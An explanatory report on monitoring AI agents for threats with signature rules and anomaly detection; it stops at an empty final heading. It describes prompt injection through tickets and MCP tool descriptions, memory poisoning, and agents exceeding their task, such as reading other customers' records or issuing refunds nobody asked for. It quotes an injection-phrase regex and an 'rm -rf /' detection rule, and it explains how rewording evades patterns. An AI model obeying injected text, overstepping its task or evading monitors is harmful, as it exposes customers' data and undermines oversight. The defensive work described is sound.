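# Combining anomaly detection with signature matching to detect new threats in AI agent behaviour

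## What are signature matching and anomaly detection, and what do they look for in an AI agent?

Signature matching and anomaly detection are the two classic methods of intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches records of activity for signs of attack. Signature matching compares activity with patterns that people wrote to describe known threats. Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a model of normal behaviour. Security teams developed both to monitor human users, servers and networks, and researchers now apply them to AI agents.

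An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in several steps. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or an email client. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans its own sequence of actions. This planning makes detection harder because an agent may handle the same request in two different ways, whereas a payroll program runs the same code every month. A defender therefore can't determine an agent's normal behaviour from its source code and has to work from records of what it did.

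### A support agent and its trace

Suppose a company runs an agent that answers customer-support tickets. The agent has four tools: one each to search tickets, read customer records, summarise text and send replies. A customer complains of a double charge, and the agent handles the complaint in four steps.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_tickets | customer 4417, open tickets | ticket 80312, "double charge in March" |
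| 2 | read_record | customer 4417, billing | two charges of £29 on 3 March |
| 3 | summarise | ticket 80312, billing record | a 60-word summary |
| 4 | send_reply | address on ticket 80312, text of reply | sent |

Each row is a tool call, which is one request to an outside function, with its arguments and the response. A trace is the ordered record of what the agent did in the session. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trace as a sequence of steps $(s_1, \dots, s_m)$, where each step $s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t)$ holds a tool name, the arguments and the response. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a system that intercepts tool calls before they run, puts the user's prompt at the start of the trace. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, also include the reasoning that the agent writes before each action.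 All of these versions include the tool calls, which matter because, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, a hijacked agent has to act through its tools.

### What can go wrong

The threat researchers discuss most is prompt injection, where someone places text in material an agent reads to give it new instructions. For example, someone could open a ticket with the company above and hide a line in it telling the agent to look up other customers and mail their details to an outside address. This is *indirect* prompt injection because the line reaches the agent through a tool response, not from its user. According to Chu, the problem arises because most implementations feed tool responses back to the model as if they carried authority, when instructions from the developer, the company and the user should outrank anything the agent finds in its surroundings.

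An attacker can also tamper with an agent's tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before calling the tool. Chu lists a real incident in which an MCP server for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. This kind of attack can be very hard to find in a trace. If the send_reply tool itself added a hidden recipient, the record of the support agent's session would still show the same four rows.

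In other cases the user misuses the agent. For example, an employee with a valid login asks the support agent for a former partner's home address, and the agent does what its user asked.

An agent may also exceed its task without any attacker involved. While investigating a double charge, it might read the records of forty other customers to see whether they had the same trouble, or issue a refund that nobody requested. Detecting this is part of the same monitoring problem, since the records and the tools are the same. Liu and colleagues describe a related fault, "unwarranted continuation", in which an agent carries on after the task is finished or has become impossible.

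Some of these threats span more than one session. Text that an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory may take effect weeks later, in an unrelated session. The attacker's text is stored through what looks like an ordinary memory write and takes effect after an ordinary memory read, so no single session holds evidence of both. Chu searched the literature up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests for such attacks, so detection figures from the benchmarks in that survey don't measure how well they are detected.

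Any of these can be a novel threat, meaning an attack or misbehaviour for which the defender has no signature and no labelled example. Novelty depends on the defender, so an injection technique that another company wrote up last month is still novel to a team that hasn't written a rule for it.

### Describing the bad and describing the normal

A signature is a fixed pattern or rule written to match a known threat. For the support agent, one signature might flag any ticket containing the words "ignore your previous instructions" in its text. Another might flag any session that reads more than fifty customer records and then sends mail to an address that isn't on any ticket. Kumar and Spafford (1994), in *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, described a signature as a sequence of events and the conditions under which that sequence amounts to a break-in. They compared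 writing one to extracting virus signatures from infected files. A good signature has to be general enough to cover variations on the same attack, yet simple enough for a computer to match quickly.

Signature matching is also called misuse detection. *Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bace and Mell, 2001), a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published and has since replaced, used that name and noted that "signature-based detection" was a synonym. The method still works the same way, in that the defender describes bad behaviour and anything that matches no description passes. Bace and Mell credited it with few false alarms and quick diagnosis, because a match points to a particular attack. However, it detects only attacks that somebody has already described.

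Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a baseline of normal behaviour, rather than activity that matches a known attack. The baseline is a statistical or structural description of normal behaviour, learned without examples of attacks. A baseline for the support agent might record that nearly all sessions contain three to six tool calls, read one customer's record and send mail only to the address on the ticket. A session that reads 300 records is far outside that baseline, even if nobody has thought of the attack behind it.

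Anomaly detection goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, "An Intrusion-Detection Model". Denning hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in its logs can reveal a break-in. In the model, *subjects* (mostly users) act on *objects* such as files, programs and devices, and the system writes an audit record of every action. A *profile* describes statistically how a given subject normally behaves towards a given object. When new records don't fit the profile, the system produces an anomaly record, and a set of rules determines what happens next. Denning proposed several statistical tests, including ones based on a fixed limit on a count, the mean and standard deviation of past values, and the probability of one type of event following another. The model didn't require knowledge of any particular weakness or type of attack.

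All this applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The agent is the subject, the tickets and customer records are the objects, a tool call takes the place of an audit record, and the profile is the baseline. *Agent-Sentry* follows the same reasoning when it blocks any tool call that is inconsistent with known legitimate executions.

The idea of running both methods together is nearly as old. Kumar and Spafford reported in 1994 that most existing systems already did so, partly because an intruder could gradually shift a statistical profile until an attack counted as normal.

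### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Denning's hypothesis works only to the extent that harmful activity is also abnormal. Kumar and Spafford pointed out that activity is often intrusive or anomalous but not both, and that all four combinations occur with some probability. For the support agent, the four combinations might look like this.

| | Usual for this agent | Unusual for this agent |
|---|---|---|
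| Harmless | It reads one customer's billing record and replies to the address on the ticket. | The morning after a billing failure, it reads 300 records in order to write 300 apologies. |
| Harmful | An impostor opens a ticket in a customer's name, and the agent reads the record and replies with the customer's home address. | A planted line in a ticket leads the agent to read 300 records and mail them to an outside address. |

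An anomaly detector can separate the columns of this table but not the rows. The 300 apologies and the 300 stolen records both depart from the baseline, and by the same amount if the baseline covers only the number of records read. When the detector raises an alarm, someone should look at the session to find out whether an attack took place.

The impostor's ticket is the more worrying case, because every call in that session is routine for the agent. Kumar and Spafford had already noted that an intruder can build an attack from steps that are each normal, and Chu makes the same point about agents, which can cause harm by combining actions they had permission to take. Methods that score whole sequences of calls detect some of these cases, but not the impostor's, because that sequence is ordinary too. A signature can catch the impostor if someone has foreseen the trick. For example, a rule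 that flags any reply containing a home address would catch the first attempt, but it would also flag some innocent replies.

### Anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers

A good deal of the research on agents uses "anomaly detection" to describe supervised classifiers, which learn to separate normal from malicious activity using labelled examples of both. An anomaly detector, as this report uses the term, learns only the range of normal activity and treats everything outside it as suspect.

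In *TrajAD*, Liu and colleagues call their task "trajectory anomaly detection" but define it as supervised. Their data set contains 63,484 traces, half of them normal. To make the other half, they inserted errors into good traces and had a language model write the rest of each session. They then fine-tuned a small language model on the resulting data. The anomalies are wrong steps, wasted steps and failures to stop, and none involve an attacker. This work is useful for making agents reliable, but a security team that chose it for its name would get neither an unsupervised detector nor one built to catch attacks. The related-work section of *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also has a heading for agent anomaly detection, under which it lists two detectors that it describes as supervised. One of these raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data.

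The distinction matters most for novel threats. A classifier may not flag an unfamiliar attack as malicious, because its training data contained nothing like it. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on labelled traces from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, and then tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models under injection attack. The detectors were about as good as chance at ranking hijacked sessions above benign ones. The same designs did much better when trained on AgentDojo, so its traces do contain information that helps separate the two. The tools, the tasks and the meaning of the labels also differed between the benchmarks, so the failure can't be attributed to unfamiliar attacks alone. Still, the result suggests that what a classifier learns from one set of attacks may not carry over to another. An anomaly detector might not have done better,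 since new tools and tasks can also make its baseline less reliable.

In practice, the distinction between the two methods is not always clear. A detector may learn its baseline from benign traces but use labelled attacks to set its alarm threshold, which makes its published results look better than a team without such attacks could expect. When a paper describes an "anomaly detector", it is worth checking whether its builders needed malicious examples at any point, including to set the threshold.

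### Four measures of a detector

Most detectors give each session a score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. For example, Abbasi and colleagues tested a logistic regression classifier that uses which tools a session called and ten behavioural features, such as session length. Its threshold flags 80% of the attacks in its training data. The rates they report for 1,656 new sessions from the same benchmark work out to roughly these counts.

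| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 641 | 190 | 831 |
| Not hijacked | 158 | 667 | 825 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 641 out of 831, or 0.771. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, 158 out of 825, or 0.192. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 641 out of 799, or about 0.80.

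Those three numbers all change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a detector gives a random malicious case a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. If two malicious sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious session scores higher in five of the six malicious–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The logistic regression reaches 0.879, while the detectors that failed to carry over to AgentDojo scored between 0.473 and 0.520.

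Precision depends on how common attacks are, while AUROC, the detection rate and the false positive rate don't, so long as the kinds of session stay the same. The precision of 0.80 above comes from a test in which half the sessions were hijacked. For the same detector at the same threshold, Abbasi and colleagues put precision at 0.076 when attacks make up 2% of sessions.

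## What can a fixed pattern list catch in agent activity, and what does it miss?

A fixed pattern list catches a known threat only when the threat roughly matches the form the rule's author described. The list needs no record of an agent's past behaviour, so a security team can switch it on before the agent starts work. The number of attacks it catches and the amount of harmless work it flags depend a good deal on where the team applies it and whom the rules were written for.

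### From raw text to a decision

A typical pattern layer converts each text or event to a standard form, compares it with the patterns, grades any match and acts on the grade. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) built one for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. It screens the user's message and is the first of three layers in their framework.

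The standard form matters because the software compares characters, and two messages that look identical on screen may contain different ones. Ahmed and colleagues convert variant Unicode characters to standard ones, collapse repeated spaces and decode any text in Base64 or URL encoding. A ticket that a customer pasted from a PDF, with extra spaces between the words, then matches the same patterns as it would without them.

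The software next compares the message with a library of signatures for phrases that assign the model a new role, ask for its system prompt (the standing instructions from the company that runs it), or tell it to disregard its instructions. Some signatures are exact patterns, while others require certain words to appear close together.

The software responds to each match based on its confidence score and the thresholds each company sets. It can let the message through with a flag for later checks, replace the matching words with a neutral placeholder, or block the message and send the user a general refusal. For a support agent, a flag would often be better, because a customer may be quoting a suspicious email that they want the company to look at.

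### Text, commands and files

Security teams often write patterns for text as regular expressions, a compact notation for families of similar strings. This one covers a familiar injection phrase:

```
\bignore\s+(all\s+)?(your\s+|the\s+)?previous\s+instructions\b
```

Here `\s+` stands for one or more spaces, and a question mark makes the group before it optional, so the rule matches both "ignore previous instructions" and "ignore all your previous instructions".

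A team can run the same expression on anything the agent reads. Ahmed and colleagues apply a shorter version of their library to the documents the chatbot retrieves, and remove or mark any passage that matches. Agent Threat Rules, an open rule set for AI agents, covers more of the session. Its plugin for ADK, Google's Agent Development Kit, checks the user's message, the full request to the model and every tool call, and halts or blocks any that match. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, the set has more than 400 rules, each with the attack pattern, the field to inspect and test cases to show that the rule works.

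Pattern lists can also be used to check what an agent is about to do. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer that checks requests from a company's agents before they run. One component compares each request with pattern lists that the company stores locally. The paper's example list contains destructive Linux commands, including `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine. Other lists can hold injection phrases, dangerous database statements or patterns specific to the company. The component returns a threat category, and the company's policies then allow the request, deny it or hold it until a person approves. If several policies apply, a denial overrides the other decisions.

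A team that already collects its records in a log-search system might write the same check in Sigma, an open format for describing log events. A Sigma rule specifies a log source, the field values to look for and a condition that combines them. This example uses invented names for the log source and fields:

```yaml
title: Agent tries to delete all files
logsource:
  product: ai_agent
  category: tool_call
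detection:
  selection:
    tool: run_command
    arguments|contains: 'rm -rf /'
  condition: selection
level: high
```

Conversion tools turn such a rule into a query for a particular log system, such as Splunk, using a map between the field names in the rule and those in the log. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) points out that Sigma's documentation doesn't specify what the common log source `process_creation` refers to, and on Windows at least two event types would fit. Agent logs can have the same problem. If one company's software records the tool's name under `tool` and another's under `function_name`, the rule above will match nothing at the second company until someone corrects the map.

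A defender can also check files before the agent uses them. Many agents load *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and settings for a specialised task. The instructions are usually in a file named SKILL.md. Patterns for checking files are usually written in YARA, a format malware researchers use to describe families of malicious software. A YARA rule defines strings (plain text, regular expressions or hexadecimal bytes) and a true-or-false condition that combines them.

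```
rule download_piped_to_shell
{
    strings:
        $fetch = "curl "
        $run = /\|\s*(ba)?sh\b/
    condition:
        $fetch and $run
}
```

This rule matches any file that mentions the download program curl and also passes something straight to a command shell, which would run it.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, built a skill scanner partly from rules like this. They collected 115,209 rules from public YARA collections and Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, which looks for malicious code in open-source packages, and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable rules. They then gave each rule a severity. Low-severity rules match behaviour that is common in harmless software, such as accessing a standard system folder. Medium-severity rules match behaviour with both legitimate and malicious uses, such as opening a raw network connection.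 High-severity rules match behaviour that harmless software rarely shows, such as sending out environment variables, which often contain passwords.

The researchers treat a match in this scanner only as supporting evidence, even when its severity is high. The software passes each match, with its severity and origin, to a language model that also uses the skill's stated purpose and the results of a trial run.

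### Measured results

Ahmed and colleagues tested their framework on three language models. The first layer, which combines signatures with a supervised classifier, cut the share of successful attacks from 71.4% to 44.2% when used alone, and it wrongly blocked 5.1% of harmless questions. The signatures' share of the improvement is unknown because both figures cover the whole layer. The classifier alone has the same false positive rate, which suggests that the signatures added few false alarms. However, the harmless questions were ordinary customer-support search queries, and the rate could be higher on tickets that discuss security.

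Part of the shortfall arises because the first layer doesn't check retrieved documents, which carried 100 of the 284 test attacks. With all three layers running, 32 attacks still succeeded, and 12 of those used new phrasings that neither the signatures nor the classifier recognised. The paper's 55.8% "detection rate" for the first layer is the share of attacks that failed. By the same calculation, a chatbot with no detector scores 28.6%.

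There is less evidence for the Unified Policy Architecture. Raghav and colleagues' engine passed all nine tests of whether it resolves policies correctly, and they report that its decisions were 94.1% accurate across 1,400 business scenarios. These tests cover questions such as whether a large purchase needs a director's approval. The paper gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the destructive-command list.

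Truong-Le and colleagues provide the most informative test because it includes harmless skills that do real work. They ran existing scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. If a scanner needed an alarm threshold, they first chose it on a separate set.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| YARA rule collections | 73 | 49 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
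| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |

The YARA rules have a precision of only 0.60, although their other figures in the table look good. Flagging every skill in the test would give 0.57. Benign skills triggered more YARA matches than malicious ones, with an average of 106 against 60. On the set used to choose thresholds, the number of matches had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so counting matches is close to useless here, at least with these rules.

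The result counts less against rules in general because the YARA collections and OSS-Detect-Backdoor were general-purpose malware tools, not rules for agent skills. A few of the false alarms may also have been correct, since two-thirds of the skills labelled benign in the full data set came from a public list that the researchers hadn't checked for malice.

The same rules were more useful as evidence for a language model than as a detector on their own, but only when the model also had evidence of behaviour. Given only each skill's contents, the model in Truong-Le and colleagues' own framework flagged 54 malicious skills and 21 benign ones. Adding the rule matches reduced these to 28 and 3. With records from a trial run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) instead of the matches, the model flagged 63 and 5. With both, it flagged 68 and 5, so adding the matches to the sandbox records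 raised detections by five without increasing false alarms. Each skill ran in the sandbox only once, so a repeat might give a somewhat different gain.

Rules written for agents may do better. Agent Threat Rules reports that its rules caught 97.1% of 666 real jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model drop its safety limits. It also reports that they caught every malicious file in a set of 498 labelled skill files, with a false positive rate of 0.20%. These are the project's own figures, on different skills from those in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. The project also scanned 96,096 public skills and flagged 1.35% of them, or about 1,300. That scan gives a sense of the workload, but the skills weren't labelled, so it doesn't show how many of the alarms were correct.

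### Why rules are still useful

Pattern matching is fast enough to run on every message and tool call. In Ahmed and colleagues' framework, it takes a median of 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 18.4 milliseconds for the framework's classifier. Raghav and colleagues measured a bigger difference between two checks on outgoing data. A scanner that uses patterns to find passwords and access keys added about 0.01 milliseconds per request, while a privacy tool that analyses the language of the request added about 2.4 seconds.

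Long lists can still slow down checking. Raghav and colleagues' engine checks its policies one at a time, and its median decision time rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies to 17 milliseconds with 5,000. Those were access policies, not attack signatures, but any engine that checks its rules in sequence will also slow down as its list grows.

A rule also gives the same result every time it runs on the same input, so a team can test a change on last month's records before it goes live. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rely on this repeatability in AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent. It checks the software around an agent, such as model servers, against 1,443 fixed vulnerability rules. The researchers argue that rules suit this layer because the components are known and the signs of a flaw are easy to see. They expect almost no false positives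 on the flaws the rules describe, though they don't report a measured rate for this layer.

Bace and Mell credited signatures with quick diagnosis, and this advantage also applies to agents. An analyst who receives the alert "run_command contained `rm -rf /`" knows what to look at, whereas one who receives an anomaly score of 0.93 still has most of the investigation to do. The strength of the evidence behind an alert depends on the rule. Some of AI-Infra-Guard's rules confirm a leak by requesting a configuration file and checking that the response contains one. Others compare a version number with a list of vulnerable versions. Another 87 need only the component's name and warn that it has a known problem. Yang and colleagues separate these grades of evidence so that users can weigh them differently.

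Finally, rules work from the first day. A new support agent has no history to learn a baseline from, but its owner can download several hundred rules and forbid a few commands that the agent should never run.

### Where rules fall short

A fixed pattern list lags behind new threats. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways of finding unauthorised agents on office computers, including a list of signatures for known agent products. The list found the real products on the test machine and raised no false alarms on nine benign workloads, but it flagged none of the 12 agents that the researchers had built without such a product. Because the researchers designed the test so that the list would miss those agents, the result illustrates the principle but doesn't estimate how often lists fail in practice.

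Automation can shorten the delay. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) presents AutoSigma, which drafts Sigma rules from written threat reports and checks that they convert into working queries. This saves analysts time, but AutoSigma still can't start until somebody has published a report. Rules also go out of date. Sigma keeps a separate category for "emerging threat" rules, which cover particular attack campaigns or newly exploited flaws and matter only for a certain period. If a team never removes old rules, they add false alarms and running time.

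Rewording can defeat a literal pattern even when the attack behind it is old.

More fundamentally, a pattern matches wording, while harm depends on purpose. The regular expression above would match a customer's ordinary request to the support agent, "Please ignore the previous instructions and deliver to my office instead." The Sigma rule would also flag `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which only clears a temporary folder. The rule's author could add exceptions, but each one takes work and may let something harmful through.

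One of the false alarms in Truong-Le and colleagues' test was for research-lookup, a skill that helps an agent search for information. Its documentation includes instructions to install a program by downloading a script and passing it to a shell, which the YARA rule above matches. The skill also reads an access key and sends it to an outside service that requires one. The framework classified the skill as malicious with a score of 92 out of 100, although the trial run had produced a score below the alarm threshold. Running a script straight from the internet is risky, but here it was the vendor's normal installation procedure. Yang and colleagues similarly note that reading a file of stored passwords may be legitimate for a tool that manages settings but suspicious for one with an unrelated job.

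Security work is especially likely to trigger rules because it involves writing about attacks. A training document on prompt injection quotes injection phrases, and a test suite for a filter contains many of them. An agent that summarises incident reports would read such text routinely. Truong-Le and colleagues had this problem with their sandbox records, which included the test agent's own refusals to carry out dangerous steps. They had to add a stage that traces each suspicious phrase to its origin, so that a warning about an attack, or a refusal to take part in one, isn't counted as an attack.

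### Rules in plain language

One response is to write the rule in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. Yang and colleagues use this method, which they call "Prompt-as-Rule", to audit MCP servers, because no fixed pattern can decide whether a tool's description agrees with its code. Each rule defines a flaw, gives the code patterns that suggest it and lists when the model should not report it. A rule for the support agent might read: "Report any reply that contains a customer's home address, unless the customer has passed the identity check and asked to confirm their own address." If the trace records the identity check, this rule could catch the impostor who asks for someone else's address without flagging the legitimate replies that a simple address pattern would flag.

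The exceptions make up a substantial part of Yang and colleagues' rules. They found that a model in this role mainly errs by reporting harmless code as a flaw, so they tell it to report only problems that an attacker could trigger over a network, and they use a separate review stage to remove false positives before anyone sees the results.

How well this works depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues tested their skill scanner with nine models, using the same instructions for each, on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark they also built. The detection rate stayed between 94.9% and 99.7%, but the false positive rate ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. A company that switches models may therefore get fifteen times as many false alarms from the same rules. Truong-Le and colleagues found that the Cisco scanner did worse when its optional model analysis was turned on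 with a small open model. The number of benign skills it flagged rose from 33 to 40, and the number of malicious ones fell from 73 to 68.

Plain-language rules also create a weakness that regular expressions don't have. The model has to read untrusted text to judge it, and that text may contain instructions aimed at the model. Yang and colleagues tell their scanner to treat everything it inspects as data, and they restrict which files it can open in case that fails.

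In Truong-Le and colleagues' full framework, the language-model stage alone took a median of 109 seconds per skill. That is acceptable before an installation, but too long for a support agent to wait before each tool call.

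## What must be recorded about an agent for unusual behaviour to show?

A detector can find unusual behaviour only if that behaviour changes something in the records the detector reads. If the support agent's log contained only the names of the tools it called, a session that mails one customer's billing record to another customer would look the same as one that answers a complaint. Tests so far suggest that the text inside tool calls helps a detector more than the pattern of the calls, at least for attacks that tamper with those calls. Unfortunately, customers would also object most to a company keeping that text.

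### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | In the support agent's session | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | The complaint and the agent's messages | An instruction planted in a ticket | A hidden recipient that the email tool adds |
| Tool names and timing | Four calls and when each one ran | 300 calls to read_record in one session | One call to read_record for the wrong customer |
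| Tool arguments and results | Customer 4417, two charges of £29 | A reply to an address that isn't on the ticket | Anything a tool does without reporting it |
| Operating-system and network events | Program starts, file reads, connections | A tool that contacts an unfamiliar server | The wrong customer's data going to a familiar server |
| Internal activations | Numbers the model computes while it reads the ticket | A ticket that the model processes in an unusual way | An impostor's ordinary-sounding request |

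These kinds of evidence overlap. A tool's result usually goes into the model's next prompt, so a full log of prompts also contains earlier tool results. If a team stops logging tool results to protect customers but keeps logging prompts, it still stores the billing record.

Researchers often call tool names and timing *metadata*. This metadata takes little space and contains little personal information, but it may not be enough even for simple counts. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises teams to choose measurements that suit each agent. For a support agent, it suggests the volume of outgoing email and the number of retrievals across different customers. A team can count emails from tool names alone, but it needs the customer number, which is an argument in each read_record call, to count customers.

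Operating-system and network events are useful because neither the agent nor its tools write them. In a case like the Postmark incident, the mail service's delivery log should show the hidden recipient that is missing from the trace. AWS recommends a similar check on agents that run in its cloud, using logs of cloud requests, network connections and domain lookups. These logs can show when an agent suddenly uses an unfamiliar cloud region or contacts a known malicious address. But they seldom show why an agent acted, and encryption usually hides what a connection carried.

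### Where the records come from

Many agents can produce these records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does. For example, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that the coding agent Claude Code can send out OpenTelemetry data that includes tool names. The standard's basic unit is the *span*, which describes one operation and has a start and an end time. The span for a whole session links to smaller spans for each call to the model and each tool call. The last step of the support agent's session might produce this one:

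```
name:                        execute_tool send_reply
start, end:                  09:14:07.210, 09:14:07.655
gen_ai.tool.name:            send_reply
gen_ai.tool.call.id:         call_0004
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments:  {"to": "customer@example.com", "text": "..."}
gen_ai.tool.call.result:     sent
```

With the default settings, the last two lines would be missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name, but its arguments and result, like prompts and responses, are recorded only if a team turns them on. According to the document, such text is often sensitive and large, so it may be expensive to store, fall under regulation and need tighter access controls than ordinary operational data. These are good reasons, but a team that keeps the defaults records little beyond tool names, times and errors.

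A baseline also requires a record of which calls belong together. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation. TinyFish points out that the agent fields identify the software but not who authorised it to act, or within what limits. Salesforce hosts agents that its customers build, and its early logs recorded what happened but not which user or agent caused it, so the security team couldn't tell a busy user from a hijacked agent (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*).

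Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported in August 2026 that the OpenTelemetry conventions for AI were marked as in development and had no official release. Field names may therefore change, and a baseline that relies on a renamed field would break in the same way as a Sigma rule with a wrong field map.

A team can also collect records at a *gateway*, a server that tool calls pass through to reach the tools. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that carries traffic to MCP servers, to language models and between agents. According to Traefik, a vendor of gateway software, a gateway should check the caller's identity and record who called which tool, with what arguments, and whether the company's policy allowed it. The main advantage for anomaly detection is that agents built on different software all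 leave records in the same format.

A gateway has no record of calls that bypass it. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* warns that employees may connect to remote MCP servers that their IT department doesn't know about, and recommends looking for this traffic in the company's network logs. An agent that runs commands on its own machine can also bypass a tool gateway, and operating-system events may then be the only independent record.

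### How much the text of a tool call adds

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Sultan Zavrak, May 2026) has the most direct comparison between metadata and content. Zavrak trained the same type of classifier on two descriptions of the same sessions, one without the text of the tool calls and one consisting of that text.

The main test used RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which agents carry out 80 tasks with calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. It supplied 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker changed a tool's arguments in 7% of the attacks, falsified the tool's response in 11%, and did both in the remaining 82%.

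The metadata description gave each call's tool name, the length of its response and a *hash* of its arguments. A hash is a number computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same number, but similar texts, such as arguments that differ only in naming customer 4417 or customer 4418, give unrelated numbers. The description did not include times or the number of records each call returned.

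For the content description, a small language model turned the arguments and the response into *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384, that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model used only the first 512 characters of each text.

The classifier was GraphSAGE, a neural network that works on graphs. Each tool call was a point in the graph, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that appeared to pass data from one to the other. GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The metadata score is a rough figure because it varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

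Simpler classifiers did as well or better with the same text embeddings:

| Classifier, using content | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.128 |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.191 |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.071 |

Random forest and XGBoost are tree ensembles, which combine the output of many small decision trees. Zavrak gave them the average and maximum of each embedding number over the whole session, which discards the order of the calls. One of these classifiers still got the best result in the table, so nearly all the useful evidence was in the wording, at least for these attacks.

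Detectors that rely on embeddings often miss small changes. In one run, GraphSAGE detected 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, 82% of those that altered only responses, and 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered only arguments. Zavrak explains that swapping one file path or document number for another barely changes the embedding. For the support agent, reading customer 4418 instead of customer 4417 changes a single digit. A rule that compares the customer number in the call with the one on the ticket would catch this every time, provided both numbers are recorded.

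Results were also weaker on ATBench, a benchmark with 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions and 2,084 different tools. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that detected 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of benign sessions. Zavrak attributes the drop to subtler attacks and to shorter sessions, which typically have two or three tool calls and so provide less text to analyse.

The gap between 0.640 and 0.917 may overstate the value of content. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the benign ones came from eight. A classifier that reads text could partly be recognising how glm-4-flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata didn't reveal which model was used, but RAS-Eval has too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to run the test on that model alone.

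### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The metadata score would have been far better if the test had split sessions at random between the training set and the test set, as researchers usually do. RAS-Eval has about 55 sessions for each task, so with a random split nearly every task in the test set also appears in the training set. A classifier can then do well by learning facts about particular tasks. For instance, it might learn that an untampered response in a certain alarm task is always 31 characters long, which is no help with other tasks.

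Zavrak prevented this with a *task-disjoint* split, which puts all the sessions of a task in the same set. Of the 80 tasks, 70% went to training and 20% to testing, and the remaining 10% served to decide when training should stop. Zavrak then measured the difference with GAT, another graph network:

| Evidence | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

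Tool names and response lengths are nearly sufficient for detection on the random split, but a detector that relies on them and stores no text performs poorly when the agent gets a new kind of task.

However, the task-disjoint figure may be too low for an agent with a narrow job. If the support agent handles the same five kinds of ticket all year, its baseline should include what is normal for each kind. Metadata might then do better than 0.640, though real tickets vary more than repeated runs of a benchmark task.

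All of Zavrak's detectors are supervised classifiers trained on labelled attacks of the same three types as those in the test. The results therefore show which parts of the records help distinguish these attacks from benign sessions, but not that a detector would find unknown threats. Zavrak also tried training a network on benign sessions first, but it still needed labelled attacks afterwards, and the extra step brought no reliable benefit. With 5% of the labels, this network scored 0.556, against 0.707 for one trained on the labels alone.

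The poor metadata result probably carries over to anomaly detection better than the good content result does. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled attacks could hardly separate them from benign cases by tool name, hash and response length, so an anomaly detector given the same three fields and no labels is unlikely to manage it. The classifier with access to text scored well, but it was also trained on labelled attacks, and attacks may not look unusual to a detector trained only on benign text.

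### Signals from inside the model

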